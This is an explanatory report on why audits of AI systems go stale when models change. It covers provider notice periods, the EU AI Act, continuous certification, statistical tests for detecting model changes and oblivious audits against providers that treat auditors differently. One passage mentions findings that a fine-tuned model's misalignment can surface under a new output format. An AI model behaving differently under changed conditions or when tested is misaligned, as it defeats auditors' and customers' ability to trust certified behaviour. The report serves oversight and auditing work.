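When a provider retires a model, the deployer usually moves to the successor and may want to keep the old audit. Facchini's results seem to support this in one respect. Every model favoured elite founders in all sixteen runs of the original pitch. The premium for elite founders also passed the strict test in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch in the last round, which used six pitches. All three failures came from gpt-5.6-sol.

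The size and form of the premium were less stable between versions. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded elite founders about 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among funded founders, however, the extra amount given to elite founders fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who re-checked only the amounts paid to funded founders would report that the bias had shrunk by two-thirds, even though the overall premium had more than doubled.

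The gap in euros fell slightly between Mistral's old and new models. The standardised premium rose from 0.23 to 0.51, but only because the new model's amounts were much less spread out. Someone who looked only at the standardised premium could wrongly conclude that the bias had doubled.

Of the four changes in the elite premium, only DeepSeek's remains significant after correction for the 36 comparisons in this part of the study. The DeepSeek pair is also one of the three in which the successor was measured a year after the original, so the passage of time may explain some of the difference. The OpenAI pair does not have this problem, and its overall pattern of effects differed between the two models, but the rise in its elite premium could be chance.

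### Evidence anchoring

Facchini explains these results with a theory called evidence anchoring, in which an audit's useful life depends on where the audited property resides and who controls changes to the model. The property may belong to a single model, like a flaw from one bad training run, or to a whole class of models, like a bias they all absorbed from similar data. The organisation accountable for the system may control the changes, or someone else may. If the insurer ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it would decide when the model changed and know when its audit had lapsed.

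A class-wide bias is difficult to deal with when a provider controls the model. The bias persists when the provider replaces the model, but the evidence applies only to the model that was audited. The insurer then has to account for a system it doesn't control, using a report on a model that may no longer exist.

The theory suggests two remedies. Auditors could test a property across all of a provider's successive models, so that the finding doesn't depend on any one of them. Or providers could give deployers back some control by leaving fixed versions unchanged, announcing changes in advance, and stating in every response which version produced it.

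The evidence for the theory is thin. It comes from one author's preprint about one task, and Facchini formulated the theory and most of the hypotheses after collecting the first two rounds of data. The choice of property is a bigger problem. Facchini chose the elite premium because it was already present across all models. Finding it again in the successors shows that some biases persist, but gives little evidence of how many do.

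Other properties have changed greatly between versions. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released between March and June 2025, for willingness to persuade people of harmful things. In categories such as physical violence, the latest version attempted this about 50 percentage points less often. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found three times as many negative behaviours per turn in ChatGPT-4o as in ChatGPT-5. Providers work hard to change such behaviours, but few are likely to be training their models not to favour Harvard.

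Facchini's data show a bias persisting, but most certificates report that a system has little or none of a problem, and nothing in the study suggests that a clean result persists in the same way. For the claims agent, the insurer could use a class-wide audit to decide which biases to look for in its next model, but couldn't get that model's error rate from it.

### How much warning providers give

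If the provider decides when an audit expires, an early warning would at least let the deployer prepare. Facchini read the public documentation and terms of the five providers and Together AI in October 2026, and coded 43 passages on how they change and retire models. (One person did the coding, with help from a language model, so nobody has checked how far a second reader would agree.)

OpenAI and Mistral say they give six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and Anthropic says it gives 60 days. Together AI gives two to three weeks, or three days when it redirects requests to another model. Google states no minimum notice period for its stable models.

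In the two cases where Facchini could compare stated and actual notice, both providers gave less than they had stated. Mistral gave three months for mistral-large-2411 instead of six. OpenAI also gave three months for gpt-4.1, whose shutdown it announced on 14 October 2026. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. Customers have little recourse, because the notice periods appear in web documentation that the provider can edit. None of the public contracts guarantees a stable model or a fixed notice period before a particular model changes, though a large customer may be able to negotiate better terms.

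Redirects can happen much faster than retirements. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026, and on 8 October it began sending requests for that name to gemini-3.8-flash. An audit of the older model would have described the system behind that name for eight weeks at most. Google announced the redirect in its changelog, so an auditor who looked only at the model's responses would have missed the announcement.

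Developers usually date product drift on a web page, but they mostly don't date version drift. OpenAI's documentation says that its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year and that these changes can alter the output of an unchanged model, but it doesn't say when they happen. Anthropic promises not to change its fixed versions, but the promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. It did date one such change, on 1 July 2026, when it redeployed its model Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter.

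### An illustrative model

A small calculation shows how the timing of audits interacts with the timing of changes. It is an illustration, and its inputs are invented. Suppose that material changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per day, and that each one makes the certificate inaccurate until the next audit. The chance that no change has arrived t days after an audit is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the T days between audits gives the share of time for which the certificate is accurate:

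(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT).

Cho and Garcia-Molina's *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* derives the same formula for a search engine that keeps a copy of the web and revisits each page at fixed intervals.

Suppose the claims agent undergoes one material change every 90 days on average, so λ = 1/90 per day. With yearly audits, λT is about 4.06 and the certificate is accurate 24% of the time. By 2 May, two months after the audit, the probability that it is still accurate has fallen to about 50%. With an audit every 90 days, λT is 1 and the certificate is accurate 63% of the time.

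The alternative is to re-audit after each change. If a re-audit takes 10 days and the system doesn't change again during that time, the certificate is accurate for 90 days on average and then inaccurate for 10, so it is accurate 90 / (90 + 10) = 90% of the time.

| When audits happen | Audits per year | Share of time accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Every 365 days | 1 | 24% |
| Every 90 days | About 4 | 63% |
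| Every 30 days | About 12 | 85% |
| After each change, taking 10 days | 3 or 4 | 90% |
| After each change, noticed 30 days late, then taking 10 days | About 3 | 69% |

Auditing after each change works better than auditing quarterly, with about the same number of audits, because the auditor never re-examines an unchanged system. This advantage depends on learning of changes promptly. If the insurer notices each one 30 days late, the share falls to 69%, not much better than under the quarterly schedule. An insurer that knows in advance when its model will be retired can have the successor audited before switching and avoid any gap.

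The model treats scheduled audits as instantaneous and assumes that every material change voids the whole certificate, though a new email tool, for example, may leave an accuracy finding intact. It also omits changes that undo themselves, as the one in Opus 5 did. Its assumption that no further changes occur during a re-audit matters less. If changes arrived at random, they would interrupt about one re-audit in ten, and if the auditor then started again, the share would fall only from 90% to 89.5%. The weakest input is the rate of change, which Facchini's study can't supply because two tests a year apart can't show how many changes came in between.

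The assumption that changes arrive randomly and independently is also doubtful. Cho and Garcia-Molina found that it described changes to real web pages well, but Li, Cline and Loguinov point out in *On Sample-Path Staleness in Lazy Data Replication* (2016) that updates driven by human behaviour often follow more complicated patterns, in which the timing of one update is related to that of others and the rate shifts over time. Changes to AI products may well cluster, because one launch can bring a new model, new defaults and the retirement of an old version. Three of the four models in the first audit went out of service within 18 days of each other, though they came from three different companies. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) lists ChatGPT releases on 29, 30 and 31 October 2024, and then none for almost three weeks.

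The formula can be too pessimistic when changes come in groups. If the same number of changes came in groups of three, with one group every 270 days on average, a yearly audit would be accurate 55% of the time instead of 24%, because the first change in each group would void the certificate before the other two arrived. Customers are worse off if changes regularly follow soon after audits. Li and colleagues warn that a copy refreshed at perfectly regular intervals can, in the worst case, be out of date all the time. An insurer would come close to that if it commissioned its audit every February and its provider launched a new model every March. Customers would face the same problem if a firm knew the audit date and saved its changes for the day after, which is a reason to vary the dates.

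## Which changes should end a certificate's validity?

A certificate can end on a fixed date, when the system changes materially, or when a change falls outside the range the auditor approved in advance. Anyone can read an expiry date off the certificate. A material-change rule works only if somebody who knows of the change recognises that it matters and reports it. Advance approval lets the insurer make permitted changes without asking, but the auditor has to vouch for versions of the system that nobody has built yet.

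### Expiry by date

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an audit's validity depends only on its date. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group the tool selects most often. If a tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the women's impact ratio is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. The employer must publish a summary of the results, the date of the audit and the date it began using the tool, and must give applicants in the city ten business days' notice.

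The law's one-year limit on an audit does not depend on changes to the tool, and the law has no test for when an updated tool becomes a different one. If a supplier retrains its model two months after the audit, the employer can apparently rely on the old figures for another ten months. Illinois's SB 315 also provides for annual audits, starting in 2028. Under the earlier calculation's assumptions, including a material change every 90 days on average, a yearly audit is accurate only about a quarter of the time.

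An expiry date is still a useful backstop because it limits the damage from unreported changes and covers changes outside the system. For example, if repair costs rise by a fifth, an insurance claims agent with the same weights, prompt and tools will recommend payouts that are too low, but a rule triggered only by modifications to the system won't end its certificate.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

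The EU AI Act combines all three rules. Before providers put a high-risk system on the market, they must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose.

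A change of purpose is fairly easy to recognise, but an effect on compliance is harder, because the provider may not know whether a new model version still meets the accuracy requirement until the version has been tested. In that case, the provider has to repeat part of the assessment to find out whether the law requires a new one.

Who judges a change depends on the type of system. For most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems and make the first judgement on whether a later change is substantial, although a regulator may disagree afterwards. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body. The provider must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment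 or only a supplement to the certificate. Using a notified body seems better, because the provider has to report changes before anyone knows whether they matter and doesn't make the final decision.

Certificates from notified bodies last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as toys and lifts. The notified body can renew a certificate after a reassessment. It can also suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate early if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider doesn't fix it in time. The notified body must report any such decision to the national authority that supervises it. A provider that discovers its own system is non-compliant must correct it and inform the deployers.

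Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including between assessments. This post-market monitoring can reveal a problem that no modification caused, such as the rise in repair costs.

The Act also allows a form of advance approval. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation. Deployers learn of these planned changes from the instructions for use. The definition of substantial modification seems to exempt more changes, since it excludes any change the provider foresaw or planned in the assessment, whether or not the system learns in use. But the Act does not limit how wide a range of changes a provider can plan, or prescribe a method for showing that every version within that range would comply.

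A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. This stops a firm from altering a system and leaving the original provider responsible, but it gives deployers a strong reason to regard their own changes as minor.

None of this applies in full yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, the claims agent would probably fall outside them, because Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but doesn't mention claims handling. In that case, the insurer and its auditor would have to write their own rule into the contract.

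### Live certification

Brundage and colleagues propose one possible form of such a rule, called live certification. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how the company deploys the system. It would also define what counts as a material change. The company would keep a current record of these conditions and warn the auditor of planned changes. If a condition stopped holding, the certificate would be flagged or lose its status until the auditor had reviewed it.

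Stated conditions can cover how a system is used as well as its parts. The claims agent's accuracy finding might depend on the agent handling only car and home insurance claims. If the insurer started sending it travel claims, that condition would fail even though every hash still matched.

Different conditions need checking at different intervals. Brundage and colleagues would review slow-moving matters such as governance and security practices once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and serious incidents would each prompt a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, including configuration and patterns of use, and raise an alert when the system departed from its certified parameters. The right interval also depends on the size of the risk and the level of assurance, so a rarely changed permission may still need frequent checks. A lead auditor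 would combine the evidence from all these reviews.

The downgrade is hard to automate. Software can easily detect that the prompt's hash has changed, but not that the agent has become less fair to claimants, which is what customers care about. A certificate that lapses at every new hash will be invalid most of the time for no good reason, and Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting. A sensible compromise is for software to flag any difference at once and for a person, or a test agreed in advance, to determine whether it is material.

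Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on what should trigger a new certification, whereas financial auditing has materiality thresholds. A financial auditor may start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit, which works because accounting errors can all be measured in money. An AI audit has no common unit for comparing a one-point rise in errors, a small bias against one group and a new ability to send email. A single threshold for the whole certificate is therefore unlikely to work, and each finding probably needs its own.

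Information security and aviation already have rules for changes after certification. Organisations with information-security certificates must keep their controls in place and fix weaknesses as conditions change. An aviation company that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval. But AI companies may update their systems far more often than aviation companies reorganise, and the effects of those updates can be subtle or gradual.

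Customers also need to be told about a downgrade. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body run a public tracker listing each company's lead auditor and latest audit conclusions. For the claims agent, even a web page showing "valid", "under review" or "suspended" would be better than a PDF from March.

### One assessment cycle under ETSI TS 104 008

ETSI, a European standards organisation, turns a similar idea into a detailed procedure in its technical specification *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026). The AI Act doesn't require companies to follow the specification, but ETSI expects future European standards to require some form of continuous assessment.

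To prepare for the cycle, the company under audit collects the requirements that apply to its system and turns each into a metric with a threshold, a measurement method and a frequency. It puts these in a machine-readable file that documents the audit method and configures the software that carries it out. Stakeholders review and approve this method at the start.

ETSI illustrates the cycle with an invented company whose model forecasts an online shop's sales for the coming week. The main risk is that customers' behaviour comes to differ from the training data.

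The check runs every day and whenever the company deploys a new version. ETSI calls scheduled reviews and system updates "proactive" triggers, and events such as worsening performance or a security anomaly "reactive" triggers.

**Measurement.** Software compares recent data with the training data using the population stability index (PSI). It sorts both sets into the same bands and calculates

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

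where pᵢ is the share of recent data in band i and qᵢ is the share of training data. Suppose that low-, medium- and high-priced goods made up 50%, 30% and 20% of sales in the training data and now make up 30%, 30% and 40%. The index is then about 0.10 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.24. Identical distributions give 0.

**Analysis.** The company has set a limit of 0.20. In ETSI's example the measured value is 0.27, so the software records a failure.

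The report links the failure to the requirement and to a file of evidence, and changes the system's status to "non-conformant (temporary)". It also contains a plan to retrain the model on recent data and adjust how the software scales its inputs, with a deadline eight days later.

**Follow-up.** The next cycles measure whether the correction worked.

The example shows how an automatic status can mislead. Retraining on recent data makes the training data resemble current sales, so the index will fall almost however well the new model forecasts. The company could regain its conformant status with a worse model unless it also measured accuracy. The report also describes the index as above the limit for three consecutive days, but the stated rule is a daily check against 0.20, so a reader can't tell whether the status should have changed on the first day or the third.

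Thresholds need similar care because they can be looser than the requirement they measure. In ETSI's other example, an assistant summarises customer-support tickets. The written requirement allows no readable personal data, but the metric tolerates detections in up to 0.5% of outputs and log entries because detection tools raise false alarms. The system passes with a measured rate of 0.3%. If those detections were all real, an assistant with 20,000 outputs a year would expose personal data in 60 of them while remaining conformant. The tolerance may be reasonable, but a customer who sees only the word "conformant" won't know about it.

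A company can use this procedure to assess itself, to supply evidence to an outside assessor or to support a certificate. With what ETSI calls a "living certificate", the certification body receives evidence continuously, and its software can renew or revoke the certificate. The company is liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for applying the decision rules correctly and impartially. The certification body could follow every rule and still reach the wrong decision if the company deliberately supplied false measurements.

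The procedure may help with rented models. A supplier can publish its own assessment results in machine-readable form, and the deployer's software can include them in its checks. The insurer could then learn that its model provider had failed a check, but only if the provider took part.

The specification doesn't settle which changes are material either. Stakeholders must approve the audit method again only after "significant changes" to the system, its data or the requirements, but ETSI doesn't define the term. If a system gained an email tool, its status might stay the same because nobody had added a metric for the tool. Knoblauch acknowledged in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, a set of slides from the method's development, that turning requirements into metrics can be subjective and that some aspects of quality are hard to measure. Practical evidence is also limited.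 Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) tried the method on a system that answers questions about medical images, but only as a proof of concept.

### The need for a sound baseline

Continuous checks usually compare the system with the state the auditor examined. If the audit missed a fault, such as low recommendations for claims written in poor English, daily checks for changes will still pass, and customers may trust the certificate more than before because its status was updated only hours ago.

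A baseline can also be too imprecise. If the auditor found 10 errors in 500 claims, the measured error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.1% to 3.6%. Finding 15 errors in another 500 claims later can't show whether the agent has deteriorated. With 80 errors in 4,000 claims, the range narrows to about 1.6–2.5%. Temporary behaviour, like the unusual week that Vasilyev observed in Claude Opus 5, can distort a baseline too.

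The objection is valid against checks for change, but not against all continuous evidence. If claims handlers correct many of the agent's recommendations for one group, their corrections can expose a fault that the auditor missed. The insurer should therefore compare results with the certificate's criteria as well as with the March results. Paying for a larger initial test before buying daily monitoring also makes sense. A certificate should also include a trigger for new knowledge, so that if somebody discovers a serious flaw in the original test, the affected finding lapses even though the agent hasn't changed.

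### Can one audit cover every permitted update?

An auditor who approves a range of changes in advance is claiming that the certified finding would hold for every version in that range. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, study when an auditor could justify this claim. In their set-up, a company gives the auditor a random sample of cases with its current model's decisions, but doesn't reveal the model. It also tells the auditor the set of models it may switch to, called the strategic class, F.

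They concentrate on statistical parity, which compares how often two groups receive a favourable decision:

gap = |P(favourable | group A) − P(favourable | group B)|.

They define two tasks. In weak auditing, the auditor estimates the gap and finds one model in F that comes as close as possible to preserving it. In strong auditing, the auditor must find every model in F whose gap matches within a tolerance ε, a subset called the prospect class. In both tasks, the chance of failure must be at most a chosen δ.

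After a strong audit, the company could switch to any model in the prospect class without changing the certified gap by more than the tolerance. A weak audit covers only one replacement, and the company would need further evidence for any other.

The main result is that weak auditing is possible exactly when the SP dimension is finite. The SP dimension measures how many different patterns of group treatment the models in F can produce. For example, a model can give favourable or unfavourable decisions to two people from group A and one from group B in eight ways. Changing which of the two people from group A is favoured does not affect the gap, and favouring everyone leaves the same gap as favouring no one, so there are only five distinct patterns. Because the auditor only has to learn how a model treats groups, the SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, the standard measure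 of how hard a class of models is to learn. The number of cases the auditor needs is at least proportional to the SP dimension divided by ε², so halving the tolerance quadruples this minimum.

Strong auditing is always possible when F contains a finite number of models. Leaving out a constant factor, a sufficient number of cases is

(1/ε²) × ln(|F| / δ),

where |F| is the number of permitted models. With ε and δ both at 0.05, this gives about 2,100 cases for ten models and 4,000 for a thousand, so a long list costs little more than a short one in test cases. The auditor still has to run or otherwise evaluate every model.

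The formula gives a much less practical result for a rule such as "any rank-32 adapter". The adapter described earlier stores about 524,000 numbers for one table of weights. If each takes 16 bits, there are about 2^8,400,000 possible adapters, for which the formula gives 2.3 billion cases. This is an upper bound, and the real requirement may be far lower, but it gives an auditor no practical basis for approving every such adapter in advance, although testing ten named adapters is feasible.

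Strong auditing is even harder for infinite classes. Ajarra and Basu suggest sampling models from the class to estimate the share that preserve the gap. If 90% do, a randomly chosen update will probably be acceptable, but the insurer won't choose its update at random. When the VC dimension is infinite, neither weak nor strong auditing is possible. Real models have a fixed number of weights, so this result has little direct effect in practice.

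A replacement model can preserve the certified gap without preserving fairness in every sense. If the original model gives favourable decisions to 70% of group A and 60% of group B, and its replacement reverses those figures, the gap is still 0.10, but group A is now disadvantaged. The replacement could also make many more mistakes overall. An advance approval based only on the gap would allow both changes.

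Ajarra and Basu's experiments are small. They used two standard datasets, one on criminal defendants and one on students, and replaced a simple statistical model with a small neural network or a random forest. They report in the text that the estimation error for the gap is consistently below 0.005, but their summary of results with 1,000 cases lists errors of 0.023 and 0.008. These may be different measurements, though the paper doesn't make that clear. Ajarra and Basu leave language models to future work. For the claims agent, the theory mainly supports using short, explicit lists of permitted versions rather than broad categories such as "minor updates".

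### A trigger rule for the claims agent

The insurer and its auditor could combine the three approaches in a contract. The numbers here are illustrative.

1. Every finding expires 12 months after the audit.
2. The insurer reports any change to the deployed configuration before release. The auditor decides which findings it puts in doubt and suspends only those.
3. The insurer may reword the system prompt without waiting for this decision if the new text adds no instruction about settlement amounts, data or tools, and the new version passes a fixed test. The auditor keeps the certified agent's answers to 4,000 past claims and compares the new answers with them. The version passes if the error rate has risen by less than one percentage point, allowing for chance, and the average recommendation for each tracked group of claimants has moved by no more than 2%.
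4. A new adapter suspends the findings on accuracy and conduct. A new model also suspends the finding on data handling. Any tool or permission that lets the agent send, pay or edit suspends the findings on reach and data handling.
5. A suspension runs from the date of the change, even if somebody discovers the change later. If anyone finds a serious fault that the audit missed, the auditor suspends the affected finding although nothing has changed.
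6. The auditor updates the certificate's public status within one working day, and the insurer informs everyone to whom it gave the certificate.

The insurer adds two sentences to the agent's prompt, asking it to write in plainer English. The prompt's hash changes, so the status page shows a difference and the auditor's test runs. The certified version made 80 errors on the 4,000 claims. The new version corrects 22 of those errors but gets 30 other claims wrong, for a total of 88. The error rate rises by 0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of √(30 + 22) / 4,000, or about 0.18 points. Allowing for chance, the true rise is probably below 0.5 points. If the group averages are steady too, the certificate stays valid.

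The test compares each version with the March answers. If it compared each version only with the previous one, ten edits that each added 0.2 points could double the error rate without any of them failing. The sentence considered earlier, which told the agent to keep settlements near last year's average, is also just a rewording in one sense, but it would fall outside the permitted range because it concerns amounts, and the auditor would have to review it.

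The insurer trains an adapter on last year's settled claims. The certificate records that the system has no adapters, so using this one suspends the findings on accuracy and conduct, however small the file is. The finding on reach stands because the agent has the same tools and permissions as before. The insurer can avoid the suspension by having the auditor test the adapter before release. It could also submit three candidates at once and later switch between those that pass, since the theory supports a short list of this kind.

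Once the adapter is approved, the certificate should also permit fewer kinds of prompt changes, because Dubiński and colleagues found that a new output format can bring out misalignment in a fine-tuned model. The auditor should repeat the conduct tests with each new format, since the test in clause 3 measures only errors and settlement amounts.

On 3 June, a database administrator unwittingly gives the agent write access to the claims records, as in the earlier example. Its answers to the 4,000 claims stay the same, so a rule based only on accuracy would not detect the change. Under clause 4, the findings on reach and data handling lapse at once, but nobody reports the change. The insurer therefore has to run the dummy-record check on a schedule as well as after changes it knows about.

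Suppose the check runs monthly and finds the access on 20 June. The auditor backdates the suspension to 3 June, and the insurer tells its customers that the certificate was wrong for 17 days. Withdrawing the access is easy but not enough, because the agent consults past claims when it makes recommendations and could have changed those records during the 17 days. Before the auditor lifts the suspension, somebody has to compare the records with a backup from before 3 June and, if the agent altered any, retest the accuracy finding too.

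## Can outside testing and runtime monitoring reveal a change?

The insurer can check its own database by trying to edit a dummy record, but it can't inspect a model on another company's servers. If it rents the claims agent's model, it can only send prompts and compare the answers with earlier ones, unless the provider helps. One changed answer is weak evidence because the model's wording is partly random, but a few hundred answers can show whether the overall pattern has shifted.

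### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, adapted a general statistical test to this problem. The tester sends the same prompts to a reference, such as the original weights or the same service at an earlier date, and to the service under test. To measure how alike two answers are, the tester lines them up and counts the positions at which they have the same token, meaning a word or part of a word. The test statistic is

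average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

If both sets of answers come from the same model, the statistic should be close to zero. Suppose the March answers match one another in 15 of 50 positions on average, and so do the June answers, but March answers match June answers in only 12. The statistic is then 15 + 15 − (2 × 12) = 6. To find out whether chance could produce a 6, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 6 or more, the two sets probably come from different models, or from one model that the provider now serves differently.

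In their main simulations, Gao and colleagues gave both models 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia and collected ten continuations of each passage from each model, or 250 per model. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of the models. Watermarking biases a model's word choices so that the provider can recognise its text later. The test was much weaker at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones.

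They then tested 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint is one provider's service for one model. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B gave answers as different from those of Meta's weights as the answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model.

A difference doesn't necessarily mean that performance has got worse. On a coding task, the statistical distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. For the claims agent, a positive result would be a reason to repeat the accuracy test, but it wouldn't show that the accuracy finding was no longer true.

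A test that finds no difference is also limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to eight model configurations from three unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One service's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed from the official ones on two sets of exam-style questions. The paper warns that passing would not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the answers sampled.

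### Tests cheap enough to run every hour

A model's text leaves out most of what the model computes. Before choosing each token, the model gives every possible token a probability, and some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these logarithms. The values vary between identical requests, partly because a server processes each request in a batch with other people's, so the method averages them over several requests and checks whether the averages have changed.

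To measure the sensitivity of log-probability tracking, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. They scored each test by the chance that an altered model produces a larger test statistic than an unaltered one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

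The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but changes made through adapters were harder to detect. In one small model, the first training step changed the weights about 3,000 times less through an adapter than through ordinary fine-tuning. The insurer's adapter was trained on a year of claims, so it should be easier to detect, but the study didn't test anything like it.

The researchers also followed 189 commercial endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two, including Nebius, declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 changes was probably superficial, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed.

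Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter return log probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses text alone. At a temperature of zero, the software should always pick the most probable token, so a model should begin its answer to a given prompt the same way every time. But for a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in the server's arithmetic determine which one appears. Even a small change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model gives the same token every time. The tester finds such prompts by trying short random ones three times each, records how often each token appears, and repeats the prompts later to check for a change.

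Suppose a tester has five prompts, each with two equally likely one-token answers, and sends each prompt three times. An unchanged model will give the same token all three times with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4 on one prompt, and with probability (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand, on all five. Fifteen one-token answers can therefore be strong evidence of a change. Real ties are seldom so even, and the published method compares how often each token appears. It scored 0.9 in the laboratory. Over 23 days it found lasting changes at 8 of 53 commercial endpoints. The host Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, a redirect to a different model.

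The earlier calculation of how long an audit stays accurate needs a rate of change, which Facchini's repeated audit couldn't supply. These two field studies help to estimate it. The first found 37 changes in 42.8 endpoint-years, or 0.86 a year per endpoint. The second found 8 in about 3.3 endpoint-years, or 2.4 a year. At these rates, a yearly audit would describe the model accurately 67% or 38% of the time, respectively. Both figures are rough because they count immaterial changes and leave out every change the insurer makes itself, and because the second study's endpoints were deliberately chosen to be cheap.

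Both methods also require direct access to the model. A claimant or regulator who can only submit a claim and read the resulting letter can't set the temperature or request a single token. Neither method can distinguish a new model from a software update, so any detected change has to be examined more closely.

### How many prompts a test needs

That examination has to measure the behaviour on the certificate. Suppose the auditor found in March that the claims agent correctly refuses 98% of improper requests, such as a claimant's request for somebody else's file, and wants to know if the figure falls to 95%. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates, the number of prompts needed in each round is about

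n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Here

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.0009 ≈ 585.

With 585 prompts in each round, the auditor should expect about 12 wrong answers in March and 29 in the later round. Even then, the test will miss one in five drops in accuracy of this size. The prompts must also differ from one another, since asking the same 20 questions 29 times mostly shows how the agent handles those 20.

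Detecting rarer failures takes far more prompts. If wrong answers were a hundred times rarer and rose from 0.02% to 0.05%, the same formula gives about 61,000 prompts a round. For the same reason, a small test with no failures is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% would answer 585 prompts without a mistake about one time in twenty, but would fail about 100 times a year if it handled 20,000 requests.

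Repeating the test creates the opposite problem, false alarms. If the auditor runs it every week at a 5% false-alarm rate, an unchanged agent will trigger two or three a year on average. If the weekly results were independent, the chance of at least one would be 93%. They aren't fully independent when every round uses the same March answers for comparison, so false alarms tend to come in clusters. The auditor can divide the 5% by the 52 tests, a standard precaution called the Bonferroni correction, but each round then needs about 1,280 prompts to keep the same power.

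Hourly tracking needs a much stricter threshold. The log-probability study involved roughly 375,000 hourly comparisons, so a 5% threshold would have produced almost 19,000 false alarms. The researchers reported a change only when the statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum. This strict rule makes the 37 suspected changes more credible, but it may have missed smaller ones.

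A less demanding option is to confirm each alarm with a second test before acting on it. If the auditor keeps a separate set of March answers in reserve and requires both tests to fail, the weekly false-alarm rate drops from 5% to 0.25%, which means about a 12% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Power also drops, from 80% to 64%, so this suits lasting changes, which the next week's test can catch if this week's misses them.

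### When the provider may treat auditors differently

All these tests depend on the auditor receiving the same service as everybody else. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a paper on deliberate substitution, warns that a dishonest provider may recognise test queries. Public tests are the easiest to recognise, and auditors make recognition easier still if they announce their visit.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for an auditor to read a provider's answers without revealing which ones. In its main example, the auditor wants to know whether a model that makes yes-or-no decisions about people favours one group.

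First, the auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate cases, say 2,000 past claims. The provider runs all of them through its model and stores the decisions. It also gives the auditor a cryptographic commitment, a short string that doesn't disclose the decisions but lets the auditor detect any later change to them. The auditor then secretly chooses 400 cases and retrieves only those decisions.

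The auditor looks up a stored decision using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that hides from a database's owner which entry is being retrieved. Suppose there are four stored decisions and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the list (0, 0, 1, 0) and sends it to the provider. The provider multiplies each encrypted number by the matching decision and adds up the results, which the encryption allows it to do without decrypting anything. The total is an encrypted copy of the third decision, which only the auditor can decrypt. A request for any other decision would look the same to the provider. In the researchers' measurements, one retrieval took about a millisecond from a small database and under four seconds from an eight-gibibyte one.

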